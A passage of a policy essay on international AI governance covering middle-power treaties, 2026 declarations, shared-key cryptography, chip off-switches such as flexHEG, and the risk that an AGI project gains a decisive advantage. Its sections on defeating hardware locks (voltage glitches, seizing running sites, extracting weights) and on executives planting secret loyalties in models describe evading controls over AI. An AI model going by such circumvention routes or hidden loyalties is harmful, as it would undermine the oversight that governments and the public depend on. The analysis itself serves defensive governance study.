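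A threat to sell equipment to Beijing would get Washington's attention, but carrying it out would strengthen the Chinese government, which many middle powers fear more than the American one. It would also speed up the race that the proposed middle-power treaty aims to stop. A country could hardly make this threat while promising its treaty partners to withhold equipment from both superpowers.

A United States with superintelligence might eventually stop needing allies. Forethought suggests that allies demand the ability to shut down or destroy American data centres if they lose access, though this would mean threatening to attack a much stronger country. It also suggests that they insist the United States design superintelligence to refuse to help it crush other countries. This might seem a small sacrifice to the United States, since it could still defend itself and grow as rich as it liked.

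Such a promise would be hard to make permanent. A later president could order engineers to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. To rule this out, the United States would have to permanently hand political and military power to AI, which Forethought admits might seem insane. Foreign inspectors would also have to judge whether people and other AI systems could ever overpower the protected one, a task Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

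A weaker version is more realistic. Allies could ask now to see the rules that govern AI in the US government, and press for military AI that complies with international law. They already share intelligence and fight alongside American forces, so they have a legitimate interest in both. A future president could reverse these measures, but allies would at least have a chance to notice.

Forethought lists several advantages of keeping middle powers strong. If the US political system failed, other democracies would survive. These democracies would also have an interest in keeping the United States democratic, and they might persuade the two leading powers to slow down. But a larger number of powerful states could mean more wars, fiercer competition and greater difficulty in controlling technologies such as bioweapons.

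### The Oxford plan to build models together

Forethought advises middle powers against developing frontier AI themselves because it doubts they could catch up. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, instead proposes that "AI bridge powers", well-resourced countries other than the two leaders, form a partnership and pool their chips, energy, data and researchers to build competitive models.

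The blueprint estimates that existing, planned and readily achievable computing capacity in Europe and other bridge powers would probably be enough to produce frontier models for the next few years, but that keeping up after that would probably take much more investment. By the UN panel's figures, countries other than the United States and China together hold only about 10% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. Because one training run uses only part of a country's capacity, a partnership that combined most of that 10% might match a leading model once, but matching its successors would be harder.

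Money is an equally serious constraint. Canada, one of the more ambitious middle powers, recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in the AI company Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* The $1 trillion training run that MacAskill expects would cost more than 600 times as much.

The blueprint is more optimistic about talent. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left to work for American companies, where they have better pay and far more chips. The blueprint suggests that an inspiring project could persuade them to come home. Some might return, particularly if they objected to how their employers or the US government used AI.

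A partnership would be useful even if its models were a year behind. Members could keep hospitals, ministries and armies running if Washington cut off access, and their engineers would know enough to examine other developers' claims. But the partnership would also be a new frontier developer that needed oversight, with the same disputes over weighted votes as any joint project. And members could not train competitive models while obeying a treaty with MIRI's limits. France is already trying to combine building with oversight. At the UN in September, President Macron said that every region should have its own AI models and that France would take part in the race. He also called for public capacity to audit the models.

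### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments made two joint declarations on frontier AI in autumn 2026, and two further initiatives were at an early stage.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists as endorsers the president of the European Commission and leaders or senior officials from 18 countries besides Finland and Norway, including Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders, with none from the United States, China, Britain or France.

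The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists its signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed, but Google and Meta did not. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* does not list their governments as signatories. Global News, however, lists Japan as a supporter.

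In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he gave countries a year to develop one, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office described the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

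| | Who has joined | Who is missing | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 20 named countries and the European Commission's president | US, China, Britain, France | Test models before release, share incident reports, explore a new international institution | None |
| Paris Call | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | US, China, Google, Meta | Accept independent evaluation, publish known risks, be able to interrupt models, warn others of serious incidents | No sanctions or timetable |
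| Guterres's appeal | Nobody has to sign; it addresses all countries | Not applicable | Agree a framework by November 2027 | None |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Not applicable | Keep humans in control, disclose risks and incidents, allow independent checks | Not yet negotiated |

The Call for Control has the more ambitious goal. Its proposed institution would set standards, help verify compliance, and convene governments when AI crossed agreed levels of capability. But the signatories agreed only to ask UN members to "explore" the idea, and did not specify those levels. The 20 named countries have only about 6% of the world's people and 15% of its output. Even if all of them joined the proposed middle-power treaty, it would not take effect. Of the places with the most control over chip production, the Netherlands and Germany signed, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are not on the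 list.

The Paris Call has fewer countries but more specific duties. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and the signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments promised to clarify who pays for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Those channels could be valuable because an employee of an American company who distrusted both their employer and the US government could warn Canadian or French officials instead, provided that US law did not treat this as disclosing secrets.

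Signatories of the Paris Call face no penalty for breaking their commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in it but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. Governments that signed could make the commitments enforceable by passing national laws. If Canada, France and the Netherlands required independent evaluation before a company could sell a frontier model in their markets, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to oppose a duty they had already accepted, and the law would also cover Google and Meta.

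Five of the six countries that signed in Paris had already signed the September statement, so the second declaration added only France to the coalition. Britain's plan could bring in more important countries because the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could weaken the text. Finland and Norway, which started the September initiative, do not have their own G20 seats.

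The American position leaves room for a modest agreement. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator but supported cooperation on best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger rules and emergency arrangements. The next day Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep it under human control. Talks between the two countries could become the first stage of MIRI's plan, in which Washington and Beijing issue joint declarations and exchange information. Middle powers would then have to bargain for a place in an arrangement the two had already designed.

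## Shared keys and off-switches

A treaty coalition has to persuade or punish members that break their promises, which may not work on the United States or China. Some researchers propose building the agreement into the AI systems instead, so that a model or a data centre cannot run unless several parties cooperate. A *shared key* keeps something locked, such as a model's weights, until enough key-holders agree to open it. An *off-switch* lets one or more parties stop chips that are already running.

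### How several parties can hold one key

*Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, is a way to share a key that avoids two problems with cutting it in half. With halves, nobody can open the lock if either holder loses theirs, and a thief with half of a 20-digit code has only ten digits left to guess.

Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic wraps around after 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1.

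1. Choose a random number from 0 to 10, for example 4.
2. Add it to the secret once for the first holder (5 + 4 = 9), twice for the second (5 + 8 = 13, which becomes 2) and three times for the third (5 + 12 = 17, which becomes 6).
3. Give the holders their shares of 9, 2 and 6, then destroy the original 5 and 4.

The first two holders can recover the secret together. The second share includes the random number once more than the first does, so the random number is 2 − 9 = −7, which is 4 on this clock. Subtracting 4 from the first share, 9, gives the secret, 5. The other two pairs can do the same. But the first holder alone knows only that the secret and the random number add up to 9 on this clock, which is equally consistent with every secret from 0 to 10.

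The method works for any k-of-n scheme. The shares in the example are points on a straight line, and any two of them are enough to draw it. A 6-of-9 scheme uses a more complicated curve that requires six points. A real key would be a number nearly 80 digits long. Engineers would encrypt the model weights with the key and split only the key, so every holder could store a copy of the encrypted file.

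Whoever creates the key, or runs the computer where the holders combine their shares, could secretly keep a copy. Cryptographic methods can avoid both problems by letting the holders generate the key jointly, so that it never exists in one place, and letting each holder do part of the decryption with their own share. But the decrypted weights must still be loaded onto chips that someone controls.

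### Split weights and a switch for every founder

William MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, published by Forethought, includes both shared keys and off-switches. If technically feasible, each of the nine founding countries would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The leaders of all nine would also have access to "kill switches" in the project's data centres. MacAskill wants to prevent the United States from taking full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI. His draft treaty mentions neither safeguard, so the founders would have to add them.

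A plain 6-of-9 lock would not match the project's voting rules. The United States could veto a major decision, but six other founders could still decrypt the weights without it. The designers could fix this by splitting the key into two halves, both required. The United States would hold one half, and the other eight founders would share the second under a 5-of-8 scheme. Decryption would then need the United States and five other founders, as a major decision would if the treaty included the founders' test.

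The lock and the switch fail in opposite ways.

| | Lock that needs six of nine | Switch that any one of nine can use |
|---|---|---|
| What one founder can do alone | Nothing | Stop the data centre |
| Founders needed to misuse it | Six, to run the model | One, to shut it down |
| Founders who can block normal operation | Any four | Any one |
| Result if nobody does anything | The model stays locked | The model keeps running |

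A switch that any founder can use alone strongly protects against a US takeover, but it lets each founder threaten the others. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of misusing the switch at some point, perhaps to demand a larger share of the profits. The chance that at least one of the nine does so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If two founders had to act together, the chance of misuse would fall to 23%, and with three it would fall to 5%. The founders could let any one of them stop a data centre for two days and require three to extend the stop.

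An off-switch inside an American data centre also works only if American guards let the signal through. It would be safer to make the chips run only while they keep receiving the founders' permission, so that a government that cut the cable would shut them down instead of keeping them running.

### The chance that six of nine holders collude

If each of *n* holders has the same independent probability *p* of agreeing to abuse the key, the chance that *k* or more do so is:

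P(*k* or more) = the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. For a 6-of-9 lock and a probability of 0.1, the sum has four terms:

| Holders who would abuse the key | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ | 0.0000612 |
| Seven | 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² | 0.0000029 |
| Eight | 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 | 0.0000001 |
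| Nine | 0.1⁹ | Almost zero |

The total is about 0.00006, or one in 16,000. The same formula gives the chance of a lockout, in which four or more holders are unavailable, leaving at most five, too few to open the lock. If each holder is unavailable with probability 0.1, the chance of a lockout is about 0.008, or one in 120.

These figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that six of them will do whatever one government wants. The risk of abuse is then at least 5%, nearly 800 times higher than before. A higher threshold reduces this risk but makes lockouts more likely. In the table below, the three holders outside the bloc still act independently.

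| Holders needed | Abuse if all are independent | Abuse with a 5% chance of a bloc of six | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 8 of 9 | Almost zero | 0.1% | 23% |

Six of MacAskill's founders could quite plausibly form a bloc, for example the Five Eyes countries and one other close American ally, such as Japan or South Korea.

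Choosing holders who are more independent of each other would help more than raising the threshold. Under a 6-of-9 lock, if the largest possible bloc had only three members, it would need three of the other six holders to join it. If the chance of that bloc forming were still 5%, the total risk of abuse would be below 0.1%, and lockouts would not increase.

### Chips that need permission to keep running

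Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip that stops unless its licence is renewed. Thousands of tiny circuits, or "security blocks", would each control a small but essential part of the chip. Every block would go through the same steps:

1. It generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority that controls the chips uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
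3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

An old licence is useless because the block requires a new random number each time. The chip also stops if someone hides it offline, where no "off" signal could reach it. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100's area. Several parties could share the signing key, so that no single government could keep the chips running or steal the power to do so.

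These blocks can stop a chip but cannot detect what it is computing. A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would add that ability. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components.

The *guarantee processor* is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them. It could add up the computation used in a training run across thousands of chips, then prove to a foreign inspector that the total was below an agreed limit without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. It could also stop the run from continuing past the limit.

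The *secure enclosure* surrounds both the processor and the AI chip. If someone tries to break in, it erases the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), how strong the enclosure has to be depends on its purpose. Inspectors who only want to verify past behaviour need an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, while guaranteeing future behaviour requires one that disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules.

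FlexHEG could fix two weaknesses in MacAskill's project. Chips could encrypt a model's weights before exporting them and allow only approved chips to decrypt them, so the founders could unlock the weights without any founder obtaining a readable copy. The chips could also require several states to approve a large training run, which the United States could otherwise start by itself.

### Who gets to change the rules

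Rules for AI chips would need regular updates as the technology changed, and whoever controlled the updates would have great power over everyone who used the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests giving this power to a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, who would all have to sign any change. Each version of the rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, and chips without a valid version would lock. If the approvers could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones.

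Without the option to extend the old rules, one approver could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. If China had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, its refusal would stop every other country's chips while its own kept running. But if one signature were enough for an extension, the United States could cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules while privately extending the old ones for use in a hidden data centre.

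Requiring a majority makes this harder, though with only three approvers, two could still refuse an extension until the third gave in to their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest two further defences. Chips could prove which version of the rules they were running, and the devices holding the approvers' keys could number every signature, so that nobody could secretly sign two conflicting versions.

They also consider replacing unanimity with a k-of-n vote. This would stop one state from blocking rules everyone else wanted, but a large enough majority could slow a type of chip that only one country used. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a joint veto but not individual ones.

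Aarne and Petrie propose several protections against abuse of the update power:

- The agreement would cover only genuine threats to international security, and only specialised AI chips. Phones and personal computers would stay outside it.
- Small clusters of chips could always run anything, and nobody could withdraw permission for certain approved uses. A hospital could keep running a model that the approvers had once accepted as safe.
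- If chips needed operating licences, a licence from any one of several major states would be enough. Those states would all have to agree before they could shut down anybody's chips.
- The first version of the rules could limit later ones, for example by allowing the approvers only to loosen restrictions.

The licence rule is the strongest of these because it makes a shutdown depend on rivals agreeing, but it would also make the off-switch useless against a violator with one powerful ally. Guaranteed permission for small clusters would be valuable, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be too difficult for early versions. A rule that restrictions can only be loosened would prevent the approvers from responding to a newly discovered danger.

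It may be safest to leave out enforcement and use the chips only to prove what computations they have run. A government would then gain no new way to switch off anyone's chips, and a chip's owner could refuse an illegal request for information.

Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to argue that such an agreement would probably be more stable. Suppose a state values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is 1.5 × 0.9 times the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is therefore better than keeping the agreement only if that chance is above 74%. If the state valued winning at 2, the threshold would be 56%.

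If chips only report violations, rivals can drop their own limits as soon as they detect cheating, which keeps the cheater's odds closer to even. With chips that enforce the rules, a state that breaks the lock can race ahead while its rivals are still restricted. The model understates the temptation to cheat because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe. An agreement without enforcement would also leave every state with plenty of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could start a sudden race.

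### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a simpler system in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed a permission every week. He would consider this only if making companies liable for harm proved too weak. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. In December 2025 he again called for preparing such a capability, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

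Petrie's licences work on one chip at a time, so the authority could refuse them to a particular country or company, whereas Buterin's signatures would work on every chip or on none. The three bodies could not exempt an army or punish a rival, because they would have to stop everyone's chips, including those of their own supporters. This protects well against selective abuse, but it makes the switch too drastic for an ordinary violation, such as one company training a model without permission.

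Weekly signatures would also need very reliable signers. Even if each body independently had only a 1% chance of missing any given week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 79%. If any three of five bodies could sign, that chance would fall to about 0.05%. But a deliberate pause would then require three refusals, whereas Buterin's version requires only one. Month-long permissions, with a new one issued every week, would prevent most accidents without changing who could order a pause, though the pause would start more slowly.

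### The internet's root key

A shared key with holders from many countries already protects part of the internet. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers. Those signatures ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, which coordinates the system, keeps copies in secure devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

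About every three months, a group meets at one of the sites to sign the keys that the system will use in the following months. Each site has seven volunteer key-holders from the internet community, and at least three must take part. Their physical keys open the boxes that hold the smart cards for activating the device. ICANN staff control the room and the safes, and ICANN broadcasts the ceremony online. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a backup, and any five could help restore the root key if both sites lost it.

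A threshold of three suits this case because a missed signing could disrupt much of the internet, whereas colluding volunteers would also need to get past the staff and the cameras. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of colluding and a 10% chance of being unavailable, a 3-of-7 scheme has a 2.6% chance of enough colluders and only a 0.02% chance of a lockout. The weights of a dangerous model need a higher threshold, because a delay in opening them does little harm and a single misuse could be disastrous.

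The ceremonies have run since 2010, which shows that volunteers and staff can operate a shared key for years. But they have had to improvise. In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed one ceremony for several days. Two months later, when the pandemic prevented travel, some volunteers sent their keys to ICANN staff and took part remotely. The staff then produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. This kept the internet running but temporarily gave the staff some of the volunteers' power. An AI project should decide in advance who can approve such an exception.

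The root key has also never been tested under the kind of pressure that AI would create, since stealing it would not help anyone take over a country. Both sites are in the United States and the smart cards are stored there, so a government that seized either site might be able to use the key without the volunteers' consent.

### How much of the hardware exists

Secret sharing is ready to use, but chips that could enforce an international agreement are not. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and classed on-chip measurement of computation, including the flexHEG version, as plausible but without a working prototype. It also warned that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody had published its effect on a chip's performance.

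Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that chips with the hardware built in would replace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work. If work began at the end of 2026, the replacement would be complete between about September 2030 and late 2034. That could easily be too late if AI research speeds up as much as Davidson thinks possible.

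Existing chips have some of the necessary features. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that current hardware can protect the weights of smaller models, but that frontier models need better security on the AI chips. Physical attack is a more basic problem. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that commercial AI chips are not designed to withstand it, and a government that hosts a data centre can remove the chips and tamper with them.

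Some options would be faster but less secure. A manufacturer could change the firmware, the basic software inside a chip, to require regular licences. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could sometimes get past this by disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature. Another company could instead use a guarantee processor in place of the part that connects the chip to the network. Either option might deter a company that feared being caught, but a determined government could probably defeat it.

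### Ways around the locks

A host government could seize a site while the model was running, after the key-holders had unlocked it. Short licences would limit the damage, because the chips would stop within days unless the other holders renewed the licences. But a few days might be long enough to copy the weights or carry out a cyberattack. The holders could require a fresh licence every hour during a crisis, though this would cause more accidental shutdowns.

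Dividing the key to an encrypted model doesn't protect it if someone has an unencrypted copy. The developer's own engineers may have had access to one before the key was divided, so the encryption needs to be in place before training begins. Sealed chips would help, but Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to break into only one chip to extract a model. Secretly training a new model would usually require compromising many chips.

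Millions of existing chips have no guarantee processor, so they fall outside the scheme and are harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the facilities that house them for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments with spies and inspectors should do better.

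Small sites would be hard to find. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but the MIRI treaty would regulate any group of more than 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous training requires fewer chips, finding hidden chips will become impossible before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does. Buterin considers his own scheme temporary for a similar reason, since he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer did five years earlier.

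Finally, the key-holders may fail to agree. The public is no worse off if a dangerous new model stays locked, but a deadlock over renewing licences for chips that hospitals and power grids depend on could be a disaster. Chips for new models and chips for existing services should therefore have separate keys, and existing services should continue by default. Losing the keys would be worse still, because Petrie's chips would then stop permanently. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant locations, although each extra backup also increases the risk of theft.

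## Whether the coalition itself could become the danger

A coalition able to veto any training run, switch off any data centre and punish any government would itself be a concentration of power. If its members agreed to use that power for their own benefit, nobody outside could stop them. The danger would be greatest with an international AGI project, which would both own the most capable AI and have the right to forbid everyone else's.

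### How the first AGI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this might happen without anybody planning it. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers will find out how to make AGI reliably do what they intend.
2. The project's governing board will control the AI. Somebody has to write the rules the AI follows, settle what they mean in unclear cases and decide when to change them. The board is the obvious choice, and it would then also control every later system the AI helped to build.
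3. AGI will quickly lead to superintelligence, because AI that does AI research will speed up its own improvement.
4. Superintelligence will give the project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world unless others act quickly. The project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other countries without bloodshed or sabotage its rivals.

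If all four are true, the project will for a time decide what happens to everyone else. It could publish its models or give the weights to elected governments, but nobody could force it to.

The third and fourth premises are the least certain. They depend on how fast AI improves, how long the acceleration lasts and whether the project can keep going without outside suppliers. A project that still needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories would have to bargain with whoever controls them. The second premise describes a likely choice, but the founders could choose differently, for example by giving a court the final say over the AI's rules.

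Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could stop it. A national project has no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making parts until it shared the model weights. A project run by many governments would be the hardest to restrain from outside, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the entire chip supply chain. Adding members therefore strengthens the checks inside a project if the members distrust one another, but it weakens the checks outside, so members that colluded would be harder to stop than a single government.

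Like MacAskill, Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies. It doubts that the United States would share power with every country. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

A third reason concerns the range of moral views. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens multiplies the number of people represented by that same hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This is a weak argument for leaving most of humanity out, because only a handful of leaders would cast the votes in either case, and they might ignore the interests of people who could not vote them out.

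### Why an end date may not be enough

Forethought wants the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people might do it better later with the help of advanced AI. Until then, each country's share of the votes would stay fixed, because if votes followed population, a country could seize power by creating millions of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair as real populations changed, a problem the paper leaves open. Forethought presents all this as work in progress, and claims only that the risk of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable, not that they are best overall.

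An end date protects the public only if the project loses its power on that date. Roman dictators traditionally held emergency power for up to six months, but Sulla took it without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar took it for life in 44 BC. Both commanded armies that nobody in Rome could defeat. An AGI project with a decisive advantage could ignore its end date just as easily.

The members might also fail to agree on a replacement. If the old rules then continue by default, whoever benefits from them has a strong reason to stall. If everything shuts down instead, members would feel forced to extend the project's power to keep essential services running. Only the right to train new models should therefore lapse, as with shared keys. Chips that need regular permission to run could enforce this, unless the project had already found a way around them.

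### One project or several

Supporters of a single multilateral project want to end the race between developers. A leader with no close rival can pause when its AI becomes dangerous and spend months making it safer, whereas a developer that pauses during a race may lose the lead to someone less careful. A single project would also have fewer security systems to protect, and governments could give it their best defences. MacAskill, whose proposal Forethought published, expects most of the benefit to come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

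Fewer projects may also mean fewer chances of disaster. If each project had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of five did so. The advantage disappears if the monopoly is careless, since nobody else would have a system able to contain the damage.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western developers would do more harm than good. Rivals have the skill to find secret loyalties in one another's models and a commercial reason to expose them. Competition also pushes them to sell their best AI, which keeps the rest of the world from falling far behind. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself and would probably work more closely with the US government, because a president could give one project more attention than each of five. Several projects of similar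 strength could restrain one another, like the rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5, until one became more powerful than the rest combined.

A monopoly could imitate some of these benefits, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But it would lose very little if it stopped, whereas a company that hoards its models in a competitive market loses customers.

The case for merging also depends on how China responds. Pooling Western chips could reduce racing by speeding up American development, because a country with a bigger lead has more room to slow down later. But China might merge its own developers in response, and American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project's weights would be harder to steal but more valuable, so a merger would probably do more to stop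 weak thieves than China.

Forethought suggests several ways to prevent one developer from getting too far ahead. The leader could be required to accept outside oversight, sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. With the weight sales, rivals would be at most about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold every year. They would be at most about a month behind if it grew tenfold every month, though the gap in ability could matter just as much. Selling weights would also give more developers access to powerful models, so it would work only if several developers could keep the weights secure.

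In one compromise, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let competing companies adapt and sell the models. In another, separate developers could compete but need a central body's approval before training anything much more capable. Forethought thinks the quality of the rules matters more than the number of projects.

### Companies that anyone can invest in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies in which people all over the world could buy shares. Foreign governments could invest too, with each country perhaps limited to 20% of a company. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to seize it or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom does not have great confidence in the model, but thinks it compares well with the realistic alternatives.

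Its main attraction is that most of it already exists. Governments would not have to negotiate a treaty or raise enormous sums, and current developers and their investors would have little reason to object. Rival countries would share in the profits, which might make them somewhat less desperate to win the race or sabotage the leader.

Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is about 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, ownership through the stock market would be very unequal, but less so than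 ownership of a national project.

However, ownership is not the same as control. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies.

| | One multilateral project | Several competing projects | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds AGI | Governments together, perhaps through hired companies | Rival developers | One or more companies |
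| Who is meant to restrain the builders | Member governments | Rivals, customers and regulators | The host government, the company's directors and its shareholders |
| Main advantage, according to supporters | Time to slow down, and better security | Nobody gets too far ahead | It relies on existing law and needs no new institution |
| What supporters most want to avoid | A reckless race, or dictatorship in the leading country | A monopoly that merges with the US government | Seizure by the host government |

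### What Anthropic's shareholders can decide

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave the public a share in its profits but almost no control over the company. Two special shares that earn no profit carry most of the control.

| Who votes | What they decide | How their power can end |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | It has no end date, but the company's rules can be amended |
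| The seven co-founders, through one jointly held share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | Fewer than three founders stay in their holding company for 90 days |
| Ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% | They can sell their shares |

Like the United States in MacAskill's project, the founders would win any simple majority vote even if every other shareholder opposed them. A majority of the seven founders directs their special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can decide the result. Each founder also held about 3.2% of the ordinary shares after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares give each founder another 1.6% of the total vote, so the seven have about 61% if they all agree.

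The founders' control could last a long time. They have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this would not reduce their special vote. If only three founders remained, two of them could presumably direct that vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the special share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Unhappy shareholders could then replace only some of the directors each year.

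The trust is a more serious check, because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but can replace most of the directors, who can dismiss him. Such arrangements have a poor record, though. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that discusses the only three businesses ever to let guardians of a mission overrule investors. Anthropic is one of them. Of the other two, one failed spectacularly and the other had already suffered a meltdown.

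Anthropic's structure is compatible with Bostrom's model on paper. He allows for founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, although he would ideally like control to be spread widely as well as ownership. The listing shows how easily a company can spread ownership widely without spreading control. But concentrated control also helps a company resist outside pressure. During the dispute with the Pentagon, ordinary shareholders might have preferred to drop the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and keep the revenue.

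### Could scattered owners stop a company or its government?

Suppose Anthropic had sold ordinary shares with full voting rights to 100 million people. Most would own too little to justify studying the company's safety records, and the company could keep its most sensitive work secret from them anyway. They would usually vote once a year. If executives planted a secret loyalty in a model, or the US government took over the data centres, the owners would probably find out too late to do anything.

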